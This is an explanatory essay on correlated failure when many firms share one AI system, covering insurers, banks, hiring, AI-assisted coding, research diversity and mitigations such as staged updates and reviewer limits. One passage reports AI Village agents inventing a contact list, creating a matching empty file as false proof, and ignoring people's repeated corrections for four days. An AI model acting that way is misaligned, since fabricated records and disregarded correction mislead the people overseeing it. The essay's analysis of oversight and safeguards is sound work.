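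Later work is fairly reassuring about this mechanism. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically if firms use the shared ranking strategically instead of just following it. For example, a firm might skip a candidate whom every rival will also pursue.

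Kleinberg and Raghavan measure welfare by how much the people hired are worth to the firms. A small loss by that measure doesn't show that a shared system is safe, because the measure leaves out unusually bad outcomes and harm to anyone other than the firms.

### When the more reliable system does more damage

Suppose system A has a bad day 1% of the time and system B has one 1.5% of the time. If k insurers fail on the same day, the damage is

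k + m·k²,

in units of $150,000, an insurer's loss on a bad day in the earlier example. The first term is the insurers' own losses. The second is the extra damage from failing together, such as burst pipes that nobody repairs because no insurer can approve the work, and m determines how large it is.

If all hundred insurers use A, they all fail on 1% of days, so the expected daily damage is

0.01 × (100 + 10,000m) = 1 + 100m.

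If half use A and half use B, and the two systems fail independently, it is

1.25 + 63.25m.

Under the even split, the insurers' own losses are higher because B is less reliable, but the extra damage is lower because a bad day usually affects only 50 insurers, and 50² is a quarter of 100². Its total damage is lower once m exceeds about 0.007. At that value, a failure of all 100 insurers does only about 1.7 times as much damage as 100 separate failures.

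| Extra damage from joint failure | All use A | 70 use A, 30 use B | 50 use A, 50 use B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None (m = 0)** | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| **m = 0.01** | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.88 |
| **m = 0.1** | 11.00 | 7.46 | 7.58 |

With m at 0.01, the damage is lowest when about 70 insurers use A. An even split causes more damage because A is still the more reliable system.

An insurer that counts only its own failures will pick A, though, and has no reason to be one of the other 30. If all hundred use A and one switches to B, its own losses rise by an average of $750 a day. With m at 0.01, the extra damage falls by about $2,900 a day, but that benefit goes to customers and everyone else who suffers when insurers fail together.

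An insurer might still choose B because it can win customers on days when its ninety-nine rivals are down. B would pay for itself if the insurer earned at least $76,000 on each of those days. But the insurer would need enough staff to serve the new customers, and people whose claims are stuck at another insurer can't move them.

The case for splitting also requires A and B to fail at different times. If B fails on more than three quarters of the days when A fails, the even split does more damage than A alone, for any value of m. Two models with very similar errors could therefore be worse than one good model.

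Banks face the same conflict even without a common supplier. In a simple example, two banks can each hold one of two kinds of loan, or an equal mix of both. Each year, each kind has a 4% chance of a moderate loss and a 1% chance of a severe one, independently of the other kind. A bank that holds only one kind fails if that kind has either loss. A bank that holds both survives a moderate loss on one kind, but fails if both have a moderate loss or either has a severe one.

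In an example with two banks and two kinds of loan, a bank that holds only one kind fails in 5% of years and a bank that holds both fails in 2.15%, so a cautious bank will hold both. But if both banks do this, they hold the same loans and always fail together. If each specialised in a different kind, they would fail together in only 0.25% of years. If losing both banks does more than five times as much damage as losing one, a regulator should prefer specialised banks, even though each is more likely to fail.

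In some markets, crowding does raise prices. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. On the first day, a single carrier attracted up to 76% of requests, and agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same one. Some of this concentration may reflect sound judgement, since a fixed scoring formula also concentrated its choices strongly. The popular carrier then ran out of capacity and raised its price, which sent some agents elsewhere. Mixing the three companies' models had no clearly detectable effect.

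Crowding hurt the shippers in this simulation almost at once. An insurer that joins ninety-nine others on system A gets no such warning. As the number of customers grows, its subscription may even get cheaper, while the damage from a failure rises.

### Who gets left out

Some of the risk falls on individuals who get the same wrong decision everywhere. Creel and Hellman argue that one arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anyone. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is choosing arbitrarily, but applicants have no general right to a sensible choice. The moral problem arises when the choice repeats across a whole sector. If one system replaces a thousand hiring managers who each had different quirks, its quirks can shut the same person out of a large share of the jobs she might get.

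Creel and Hellman use the term *algorithmic leviathans* for systems that judge people uniformly across much of a sector. Such a system can pass the usual tests of fairness between groups and still repeatedly misjudge the same individuals. Even sensible criteria can exclude people from a whole sector, but arbitrary ones have no benefit to offset the harm. Creel and Hellman therefore want to break up the uniformity rather than try to remove every arbitrary criterion.

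Bommasani and colleagues (2022) use the term *outcome homogenization* for cases where a person gets the same result from every deployer. They also warn about the effect on groups, writing that monoculture could "institutionalize systemic exclusion and reinscribe social hierarchy" (quoted in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). If every employer's system is biased against the same minority, members of that minority cannot avoid the bias by applying elsewhere.

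*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which Raghavan wrote with the philosopher Brian Hedden, replies that the number of jobs limits how many people monoculture can exclude. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether the employers share a ranking or each use a different one, though sharing a ranking changes which ten. Under a shared ranking, someone who narrowly misses out at one firm is at the top of the list when the next firm hires.

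If rankings are random, a shared algorithm and separate ones are equally likely to leave a given candidate without a job, because two effects cancel out. One algorithm is more likely to be biased against a whole group than ninety all are, but ninety rankings can exclude people in more ways. For example, a candidate whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. With three candidates and two jobs, a shared ranking leaves a given candidate out in 2 of 6 possible orders, or a third, and two separate rankings do so in 12 of 36 combinations, also a third.

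Under other assumptions, either arrangement can be worse. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, a monoculture is certain to exclude a group, while a polyculture may not. If no algorithm does this, a monoculture can't exclude an entire group in this way, but a polyculture still can. The paper adds that discrimination may be easier to detect when it comes from a single ranking.

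Creel and Hellman object to the same person losing everywhere and perhaps every year, and the equal numbers don't fully answer that objection. The paper replies that a decent algorithm will account for new qualifications and recent work, so its ranking will change. Different algorithms may also repeatedly give someone the same result. This is plausible, but it doesn't help a person whom the shared system misjudges because of something she can't change.

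The reply also holds only if the number of places is fixed. But a welfare agency normally has to pay everyone who qualifies, and an insurer can usually accept another customer, so when either wrongly refuses someone, nobody else gets a place as a result. In the earlier example, all three insurers wrongly refused the same 10,000 people when they shared a model, but only about one person when their errors were independent. Independent errors also give people who should be refused more chances to be accepted. If each insurer wrongly accepts 1% of these people, about 3% will find cover with at least one of the three when errors are independent, compared with 1% when the insurers share a model.

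Lending is harder to classify. The paper extends its reply to loans, arguing that lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend and people can take on only so much debt. That may hold for a small lender with limited funds. But a bank that approves everyone above a set credit score does not give a rejected applicant's loan to someone else. If it can also raise more money when it finds more good borrowers, shared errors will reduce the number of people who get loans.

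Monoculture can also benefit the people who are hired. If all firms make their offers at the same time and use the same ranking, a successful candidate gets an offer from every firm. She can take the job she likes best and may be able to negotiate higher pay. Some of what the firms lose by sharing a ranking may therefore go to their employees.

### Combining many systems into one

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* accepts that many independent algorithms can pick better candidates than one of them alone, but argues that a single system could contain them all. An *ensemble* combines the estimates of several algorithms, for instance by averaging them, and all the firms could use the combined ranking.

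If 25 algorithms each have a typical error of 0.5 and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 0.5/√25, or 0.1. In a polyculture, each firm uses only its own estimate, so its typical error remains 0.5. The paper simulated this with 1,000 candidates. Firms that shared an ensemble hired the best people, firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse.

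The authors doubt that anyone could build such an ensemble in practice. One firm may use a personality test and another may look at social media, and adding both to a central system might cost more than it gains. To include hiring managers' judgement, someone would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Correlated errors also reduce the benefit. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors of the 25 algorithms, the typical error of their average is 0.29 instead of 0.1.

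The paper also predicts that competition will limit the harm, because a firm can profit from finding good candidates whom the shared system overlooks. This is a reason to expect fewer bad hires, but it is less relevant to the damage from joint failure, most of which falls on others.

An ensemble can make outages more or less common, depending on its design. Suppose an ensemble combines systems A and B, each of which has an outage on its bad days. If the ensemble needs both systems, it will be down on about 2.5% of days, more often than either system alone. If it can run on either one, it will be down only about once in 18 years. But all hundred insurers would also depend on the software that combines the two answers, and a fault in that software would stop them all at once.

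### An estimate for financial markets

Meng and Chen try to estimate how much larger extreme losses become when many investors rely on similar AI. Their model has this form:

r = φρβ/λ′

amplification = 1/(1 − r).

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ measures how similar their AI signals are, β measures how strongly prices feed back into the AI's predictions, and λ′ measures how far trading moves prices. If many AI systems wrongly predict a fall and sell, the price drops. The systems then learn from the lower price, which can lead to more selling. If the effect of each round is a fraction r of the one before, the total is 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r), times the initial effect. With r at 0.2, an initial loss of $100 million would grow to $125 million.

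Meng and Chen estimate that φ is about 0.70, ρ about 0.60 and β about 0.28. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. They use 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 institutional managers reported to the US securities regulator between 2013 and 2024.

The percentages are calculated by putting these estimates into the model, not measured from losses in actual crashes. The estimates are also uncertain. The filings list what managers own, not what software they use, and Meng and Chen infer φ from a trend towards similar holdings. Other changes, such as the growth of index funds, could also make holdings more alike. Meng and Chen estimate β from how long prices stay away from underlying values, which may have many causes. They acknowledge that a direct causal estimate would require an outside event that disrupts AI predictions.

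To separate the effect of AI from other trends, the paper uses an *instrument*, a variable that should affect the outcome only through AI adoption. This instrument combines how receptive an institution was to technology before the study period with how much other institutions' holdings converged. It predicts adoption fairly well, but that doesn't show that it affects risk only through adoption. Institutions that are open to new technology may also trade differently for reasons unrelated to AI.

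Another test measures how widely returns vary within each group of institutions. In times of stress, the spread grew by 41% among institutions not classed as AI users and by 8% among those that were, and the 8% increase was not statistically significant. Meng and Chen take this as a sign that AI users err together in both calm and stressful periods. They caution that the data are quarterly and include few crises, so the test could easily miss a real change among the AI users.

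Meng and Chen say that AI adoption reduces market depth, the ability of a market to absorb trades without large price changes. But they define λ as the inverse of depth, and in their equations λ falls as adoption rises, which means the market becomes deeper. This makes it hard to accept their explanation of why risk should grow faster than adoption, whatever the right estimates are.

Their account of why a monoculture may last is more convincing and doesn't depend on that equation. As institutions rely on AI, their employees' judgement gets worse. Even if the pressure to follow others later falls back to its old level, the institutions may stay with AI because human judgement is no longer as good an alternative as it was. An insurer that wanted to leave system A might likewise have too few people left who could decide claims during the changeover.

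## Effects on output and innovation

Insurers that accept the risk of failing together presumably do so because AI lets them get more done. An insurer that relies more on AI to handle claims may settle more of them, whatever its rivals use. Sharing a system mainly affects what the industry tries, because a hundred insurers using the same system may all pass over the same promising idea. The best measurements of greater reliance come from programming, where nearly every step leaves a record.

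### A company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the shared code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer per month rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

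AI probably caused only part of this rise. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among co-workers whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also regard their results as an upper bound for other firms, because this company was keen to use AI tools and did not limit spending on them.

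The company increased its output partly by having people review a smaller share of it. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

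Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss faults that surface months later, so they can't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

Where people did review AI-written changes, they took about 20% longer to accept them than comparable changes but did not ask for more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds. Both findings mean that AI-written code takes up more of the reviewers' time.

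Other organisations also review AI-written code less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users account for it. Among "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without any explicit review.

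### From code to finished products

More code does not necessarily mean more products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer active on the same date a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people whose AI use was undetected.

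The table shows how output changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A *commit* is a saved bundle of changes, and a *release* is a version that users can install. The last row includes only the work the agents did by themselves, relative to the developer's earlier output.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autocomplete** | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
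| **Agents that work alongside the programmer** | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| **Agents that work alone** | +658% | +34% | +72% | Not measured |

Demirer and colleagues put the combined effect of all three tools at 180% more commits and 30% more releases. The 180% is roughly the sum of the three figures for commits, but the 30% appears to add only the first two rows and leave out any releases that the autonomous agents made possible. Part of the gain may come from timing, because people tend to adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, which does not use AI, made 23% more commits in the long run.

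Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by a *weak link*, a stage that still depends on people and holds back the rest. In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor A and people put the same effort as before into the next stage, the output of that next stage grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

With constants chosen to fit the autocomplete results, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next three stages by 43%, 25% and 17% respectively. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the first of those stages by only 59%. If insurance claims worked the same way, an insurer whose AI drafted decisions instantly could settle at most 59% more claims without giving its handlers more time to check the drafts.

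The model is very simple, and its constants are presented as suggestive. The time people spent on review was not measured. The gains would shrink in much the same way if AI merely wrote longer code or if companies released new versions on a fixed schedule.

Some limits clearly have little to do with review. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Either many of the new apps are poor or users have no time to discover them, and faster code review would solve neither problem. In the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer codebases but by only 12% in older ones, a difference that may reflect old technology. Similarly, an insurer with a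 fast AI and fast reviewers can still wait two weeks for the plumber's report.

### Why a shared system may overlook a better option

Using the same AI as everyone else can affect innovation even if it doesn't change how much work gets done. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which is otherwise not very critical of shared systems, calls this effect on innovation perhaps the most compelling objection to them. A system that always recommends the option with the best record will neglect those that have rarely been tried.

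Suppose insurers can dry a flooded floor in two ways. Years of records show that the old method works 60% of the time. A new method works 80% of the time, but nobody knows this yet, and the only evidence is three trial jobs. A system that goes by the record will recommend the new method only if at least two of the three jobs succeed. The chance that fewer succeed is

0.2³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 10.4%.

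In that case the system recommends the old method from then on. It gets no further results for the new method, so it never corrects its mistake. If a bad method did well in its trial, the system would correct that mistake, because it would recommend the method, get poor results and go back to the old one.

| | One shared system, 3 trials | Ten separate systems, 3 trials each | One shared system, 30 trials |
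|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance that nobody adopts the new method** | 10.4% | Less than one in a billion | About 1% |
| **Average share of customers who miss out** | 10.4% | 10.4% | About 1% |

With separate systems, some insurers will almost certainly adopt the new method and show that it works. But about one system in ten still rejects it, so customers on average do no better than under a shared system unless insurers learn from each other. If a shared system runs as many trials as the ten separate systems combined, customers have much better odds of benefiting from the new method.

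*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* uses a similar model. A thousand people choose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, and each picks the one with the better record. They all start with the same few results. Under monoculture they see everyone's later results, while under polyculture they see only their own group's. In the simulations, the combined evidence pointed to the better option more often when there were more separate groups. The paper proves that polyculture has this advantage whenever enough people take part. However, the measure assumes that someone eventually combines all the groups' results.

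In markets where only one buyer can have each option, such as hiring, firms that share a ranking still have to try candidates further down it, which gives some protection. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, polyculture kept its advantage despite this protection, though a shared system that pooled everyone's initial information did even better. Drug companies have an even stronger reason to differ, because only one of them can patent a given compound.

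A shared system could also experiment deliberately. One well-known technique gives uncertain options a bonus, so that a drying method with one success in three jobs would get another chance. But a customer with a wet floor wants the method that looks best today and gains nothing from an experiment that helps later customers. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn still experiment with what they show people. A few users who ignore the recommendations may also provide enough variety.

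### Why competition may not supply the variety

*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) gives a reason why companies may do too little to look for what the shared system overlooks. In his model, markets favour research that pays now over research that will be useful later, because someone else will often have improved on an early invention by the time it can make money.

Suppose a company can earn $1.5 million now from a better way to dry today's floors. It could instead work on a kind of floor that will become common in ten years, when its invention would be worth $10 million. If there is a 90% chance that a rival will have overtaken the invention by then, the company can expect only $1 million from it, so it will choose today's floors. The work on future floors would still benefit society, because the rival's version would build on it.

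A planner who took this into account would pay for more varied research, and the economy would grow faster. In Acemoglu's model, variety among researchers partly remedies the problem, because some will pursue unprofitable lines out of interest or because of what they know. The model is not about AI, but it suggests that this remedy would work less well if researchers everywhere took their ideas from the same AI system.

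### Evidence on the variety of ideas

An early experiment found that access to AI ideas improved individual stories but made them more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote very short stories, either alone or with the option of asking GPT-4 for one idea or up to five. Readers rated the stories by writers with access to five ideas about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than those by unaided writers. But the aided stories also resembled each other more than the unaided ones did, by 10.7% with one idea and 8.9% with five, as measured by a program that compares the meaning of texts.

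Asking a different model may not restore the variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it either a river or a weaver. Some of this similarity is unavoidable because answers to the same request share a subject.

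Other experiments suggest that the loss of variety depends on how people use AI. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*, modified Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having the AI write plot ideas as ten characters with different backgrounds and tastes. The resulting stories were as varied as the stories people wrote without AI. Ashkinaze and colleagues, in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked more than 800 people for ideas after showing them ideas from earlier participants, in some cases mixed with ideas from ChatGPT. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied but not individually more creative.

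*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from across science. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and there was 22% less engagement among the papers that built on it.

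The study can't show that AI caused these differences, because ambitious scientists may adopt it sooner. It also doesn't show that sharing a system narrows science. The papers it covers go back to 1980, so the AI in them is often specialised software rather than a shared chatbot. Science may instead have narrowed because AI works best in fields with plenty of data, which would attract researchers to the same topics even if each had built a separate system.

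### How sharing can help innovation

A shared system makes it cheaper to start something new. A new insurer can rent a model on its first day instead of spending years building one, and put its money into a kind of cover that nobody else offers. Similarly, programming studies suggest that AI helps people take up work they previously left to others. Agents that work alongside programmers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. In He and colleagues' study, managers gained the most, 86%, and many of them had written little code before. These percentages start from a low base.

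Sharing a system also makes faults easier to find and repair. If an error occurs once in 100,000 claims, an insurer with 1,000 claims a day sees it about once every hundred days and may put it down to chance. If a hundred such insurers use the same system, its provider could see the error about once a day, and one repair would fix it for all of them. With separate systems, each insurer would have to find and fix its own errors. The advantage depends on people noticing and reporting errors, so it shrinks if the insurers stop checking.

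Common standards spread improvements in the same way. If all insurers record claims in one format, a start-up can write a better fraud check once and sell it to all of them. The insurers can also test a new method on the same cases and compare results, which makes it easier to copy methods that work.

Finally, sharing can free up money for experiments. If maintaining a hundred separate systems costs $1 million a year each, and maintaining one good shared system costs $10 million a year, sharing saves the industry $90 million a year. In the example with the floors, paying for 27 more trials cut the chance of missing the better method from 10.4% to about 1%. But insurers may keep the savings as profit, and the savings may be smaller than they expect. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and the cost per pull request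 rose more than tenfold.

### What checks and early failures do to learning

Mandatory checks can slow innovation even when they catch errors. A team that needs five days to try an idea can try 50 in a 250-day working year, but only 25 if it has to wait another five days for each approval. Checks can also put untried ideas at a disadvantage. If a reviewer wants proof that a new drying method works before she allows its first use, there is no way to get that proof.

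But a serious failure can stop the trials. After Baidu's failure in Wuhan, regulators reportedly froze permits, but the other companies held back by the freeze could point to their own vehicles as evidence that the technology worked. If they had all used Baidu's software, they might have had no such evidence, and regulators would have had less reason to lift the freeze.

A company can weigh the time that checks take against the time they save. Suppose checks slow its learning by 10%, or 1.2 months a year, and a serious failure would halt its work for four months, about as long as Baidu's service in Wuhan was off the road. The checks then speed up its learning overall if they lower the yearly chance of such a halt by more than 30 percentage points. If the halt would also stop nine similar companies, the checks are worthwhile for the industry if they lower that chance by more than three points.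 A company that considers only its own progress will therefore check less than is best for the industry.

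## Ways to limit correlated failure

An insurer can take some measures against correlated failure on its own, such as testing an update on a few claims first. Others require a provider, an industry body or a regulator, because no insurer can see how many of its competitors depend on the same model. Most of these measures cost money every day to prevent a rare loss.

### Staged updates

A bad update does the most damage when it reaches every claim at once. In a staged update, the insurer gives the new version a small share of its claims, checks the results and raises the share in steps. The insurer keeps the old version ready so that it can switch back (a *rollback*).

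Suppose the insurer gives 10 of its 1,000 daily claims to a new version that gets every decision wrong. The errors cost $1,500, instead of the $150,000 they would cost if the new version handled all 1,000 claims. Reviewing all ten costs $50, and even a reviewer who catches half of errors will almost certainly notice at least one.

A version that is merely worse takes longer to detect. If the error rate has risen from 1% to 5%, ten claims contain half an error on average. The insurer would need about 20 days to collect 200 claims, in which a careful reviewer should find around ten errors instead of two. Meanwhile, the insurer goes without any improvements in the new version.

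If all hundred insurers start their trials on the same day, they make 1,000 wrong decisions between them. A provider could update five insurers first, which would limit the total to 50 and warn the other 95. Those five may reasonably want a discount for going first.

Rolling back to an old system doesn't undo what the new one did. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that a deployer alone cannot reverse an agent's commitment to another organisation. They recommend a period in which the deployer can still cancel. For example, an insurer that holds every payment for a day can stop the wrong ones, but every customer then waits a day longer. The report does not measure how much damage such controls prevent.

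Staging also doesn't catch faults that appear after the trial, such as misreading a date format that first arrives in January. And an insurer can't go back to a version that its provider has retired.

### A reserve system and a manual procedure

When its AI provider has an outage, an insurer needs another way to decide claims. It can switch to a second provider if that provider has spare capacity and doesn't depend on the same data centre. If that provider can take on 20 more insurers and 100 switch to it on the same morning, it can handle only a fifth of their claims. An insurer can reserve capacity in advance, but the provider will charge for keeping it free on every other day.

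The alternative is to decide claims by hand. If an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and a handler can decide 40, replacing the system completely takes 25 handlers, more than most insurers that rely heavily on AI will have. But if only 50 of those claims are urgent, two handlers can decide them while the rest wait. An agreed list of what counts as urgent may help more than several extra employees.

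Both reserves, the second system and the human reviewers, need regular use. An insurer can send 20 claims a day through its second system to check that the connection works. It can also set aside some claims for people to decide. Reid and colleagues recommend this because it keeps reviewers engaged and skilled and provides training data. If deciding a claim afresh costs $20, setting aside 50 a day costs $1,000 a day, less about $75 saved by avoiding the errors the system would have made. The evidence that this preserves skill is indirect, since it comes partly from an uncalibrated model and partly from doctors who stopped using AI.

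An exercise can also be too easy. Sharma and Pursiainen call for simulations and drills because stress and information overload impair people's judgement in a crisis. If one insurer switches off its system on a quiet day, its handlers get some practice, but only an industry-wide drill would test whether the insurer could hire temporary staff while ninety-nine others were trying to hire them too.

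### Why a second provider may not catch wrong answers

A second provider is much less useful against wrong answers than against outages. The insurer knows to switch when the shared model goes down, but it has no such signal when the model gives wrong answers. To catch them, it has to run both systems on every claim, which roughly doubles the running cost. The second system may also make the same errors, as models from different companies often do.

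Ghanem points out that shared models and training text undermine a common standard for independent checking. Under IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for testing systems and software, a checker counts as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still use the same model, or models trained on the same text.

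Different models can also pass errors to each other. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude model that was asked to look it up created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. Reid and colleagues conclude that mixing models can weaken such a chain of errors without preventing it.

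A simple program can be a better second check than another AI model. If the shared model starts treating valid policies as lapsed, a fixed rule that compares the policy's end date with the date of the damage will flag the error. Ghanem argues that such tools, along with mathematical proofs about software, restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. They are cheap to run, but somebody must anticipate the fault. They also fail if the rule is wrong, for example because the insurer misunderstood the law when it wrote both the rule and the model's instructions.

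### What the system does when nobody answers

A system that defers difficult cases to people needs instructions for when no one responds. An instruction that works well for one case may work badly when many cases are waiting at once, as with robotaxis that stop in the road. The table shows three possible defaults for a claim that no handler has looked at within a day.

| Default | When one handler is late | When every handler is busy |
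|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | One customer waits another day. | Thousands wait, including some with water still coming through the ceiling. |
| **Refuse** | One customer may have to appeal. | Many customers with valid claims receive refusals at the same time. |
| **Pay** | The insurer may overpay once. | Fraudsters who hear about the delays can collect from every insurer. |

A mixture of automatic approval and human review is probably best. The system could approve up to $500 for stopping a leak and leave the rest of the claim for a handler. With 50 urgent claims a day, this would cost at most $25,000 a day, and the insurer could cap the daily total at that amount in case fraudsters file more.

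A cap on what an AI system can do should not depend on the AI model; a limit set at the bank is a simple example. Sharma and Pursiainen cite guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that allows for non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. They conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time.

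Reid and colleagues warn that agents can keep running after the agent that started them has shut down. They recommend passing the shutdown message on to every agent further down the chain and giving each one a time limit. The time limit is useful even if the message gets lost, but a limit that is too short will interrupt legitimate work.

### Workload limits for reviewers

Limiting reviewers' workload addresses the approval fatigue described earlier. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum number of reviews that each person can do in a given period, set separately for each level of risk. If the queue exceeds what the reviewers can handle, the deployer has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

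Suppose an insurer has five reviewers and limits each to 100 claims a day. After a bad update, 1,000 claims need review. Without the limit, the reviewers might approve all 1,000 without reading them carefully. With it, they review 500 and leave a backlog of 500, so a manager can see that there is a problem.

This makes customers wait longer, and nobody has established the right number. A limit of 100 may be too high for complicated claims and unnecessarily low for simple ones.

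The limit is most likely to fail when it is most needed, because managers under pressure can raise it and additional reviewers will be scarce if other insurers need them too. Reid and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the system and how long cases have been waiting. An unusually short time per claim is a useful warning, although reviewers who know about the measure can leave a claim open while they do something else.

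### Planted errors

To measure the catch rate, Reid and colleagues suggest planting errors drawn from invented failures, known bad outputs, and past near misses. For a real past case, people first work out the correct answer with plenty of time and resources. The deployer then compares that answer with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

Suppose an insurer plants 50 errors in a month and its reviewers catch 30. The reviews cost only $250. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 46% to 72%, so the insurer could easily miss a fall of ten percentage points. If a hundred insurers each did the same and got the same result, the margin of error for the industry's average would be less than two points. That would show whether review is getting worse across the industry, but not at which insurers.

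Errors planted in a system's output test reviewers only on mistakes that someone has found or thought of, and reviewers may catch planted errors more often than the system's own. Past mistakes by the same system are therefore more informative than invented ones.

### Training separate models from the same data

If every insurer uses the same model and wrongly refuses someone because of it, none of these measures helps that person. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether a provider could use one dataset to train k different models instead of one, so that each is accurate but all k rarely fail the same person. The paper contains proofs but no experiments on real decisions.

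Suppose a customer who qualifies for cover applies to three insurers. Let q be the chance that a model wrongly refuses her, given the randomness in which past cases it learned from and in the training itself. If all three insurers use the same model, the chance that they all refuse her is also q. If each uses a model trained on its own independent data, the chance is q³. When q is 5%, using independent data instead of a shared model reduces the chance of three refusals from 5% to about one in 8,000.

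The simplest method is to divide the data into k parts and train one model on each. This achieves the full reduction to qᵏ if each part is as large as the original training set, so it needs k times as much data.

Splitting a fixed amount of data between two models leaves each with fewer cases to learn from. The paper shows that this can still be worthwhile under certain assumptions. Let n be the number of cases in each half and d the *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how complex the possible rules are. The chance that two models trained on separate halves are both wrong about a random person is at most proportional to d/n. In the worst case, a single model trained on all the data can have an error rate proportional to (d/n) × log(n/d), which is larger when n is much bigger than d.

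#### Training again on the same data

Collecting more data may be impossible, so the paper also considers training k models on the same data, each with a new random *seed*. The seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the order in which the program reads the cases. If a model wrongly refuses the customer because of an unlucky seed, a model trained with another seed may avoid the error, but if the data are misleading about people like her, all k models will probably refuse her.

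The paper guarantees an improvement if the training method is *pointwise replicable*. This means that two models trained with the same seed on different datasets from the same population give the customer the same answer with probability at least 1 − ρ. A small ρ means her result depends little on the particular dataset.

In the proof, each seed has a usual answer for the customer, the one it gives on most datasets. If that answer is wrong, the seed gives her a wrong answer on at least half of all datasets. The average failure rate over all combinations of seed and dataset is q, so at most a share 2q of seeds can have a wrong usual answer.

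The other source of error is a dataset that makes seeds depart from their usual answers. On average, at most a share ρ of seeds do so. It follows that on at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets, no more than a share √ρ of seeds depart from their usual answer. On these datasets, a new seed is wrong with a probability of at most 2q + √ρ, and therefore

P(all k models are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With q at 5%, ρ at 1% and three models, the limit is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The guarantee holds for at least 90% of datasets. If the provider's dataset is one of the others, all three models may refuse her, and training a fourth with another seed may not help.

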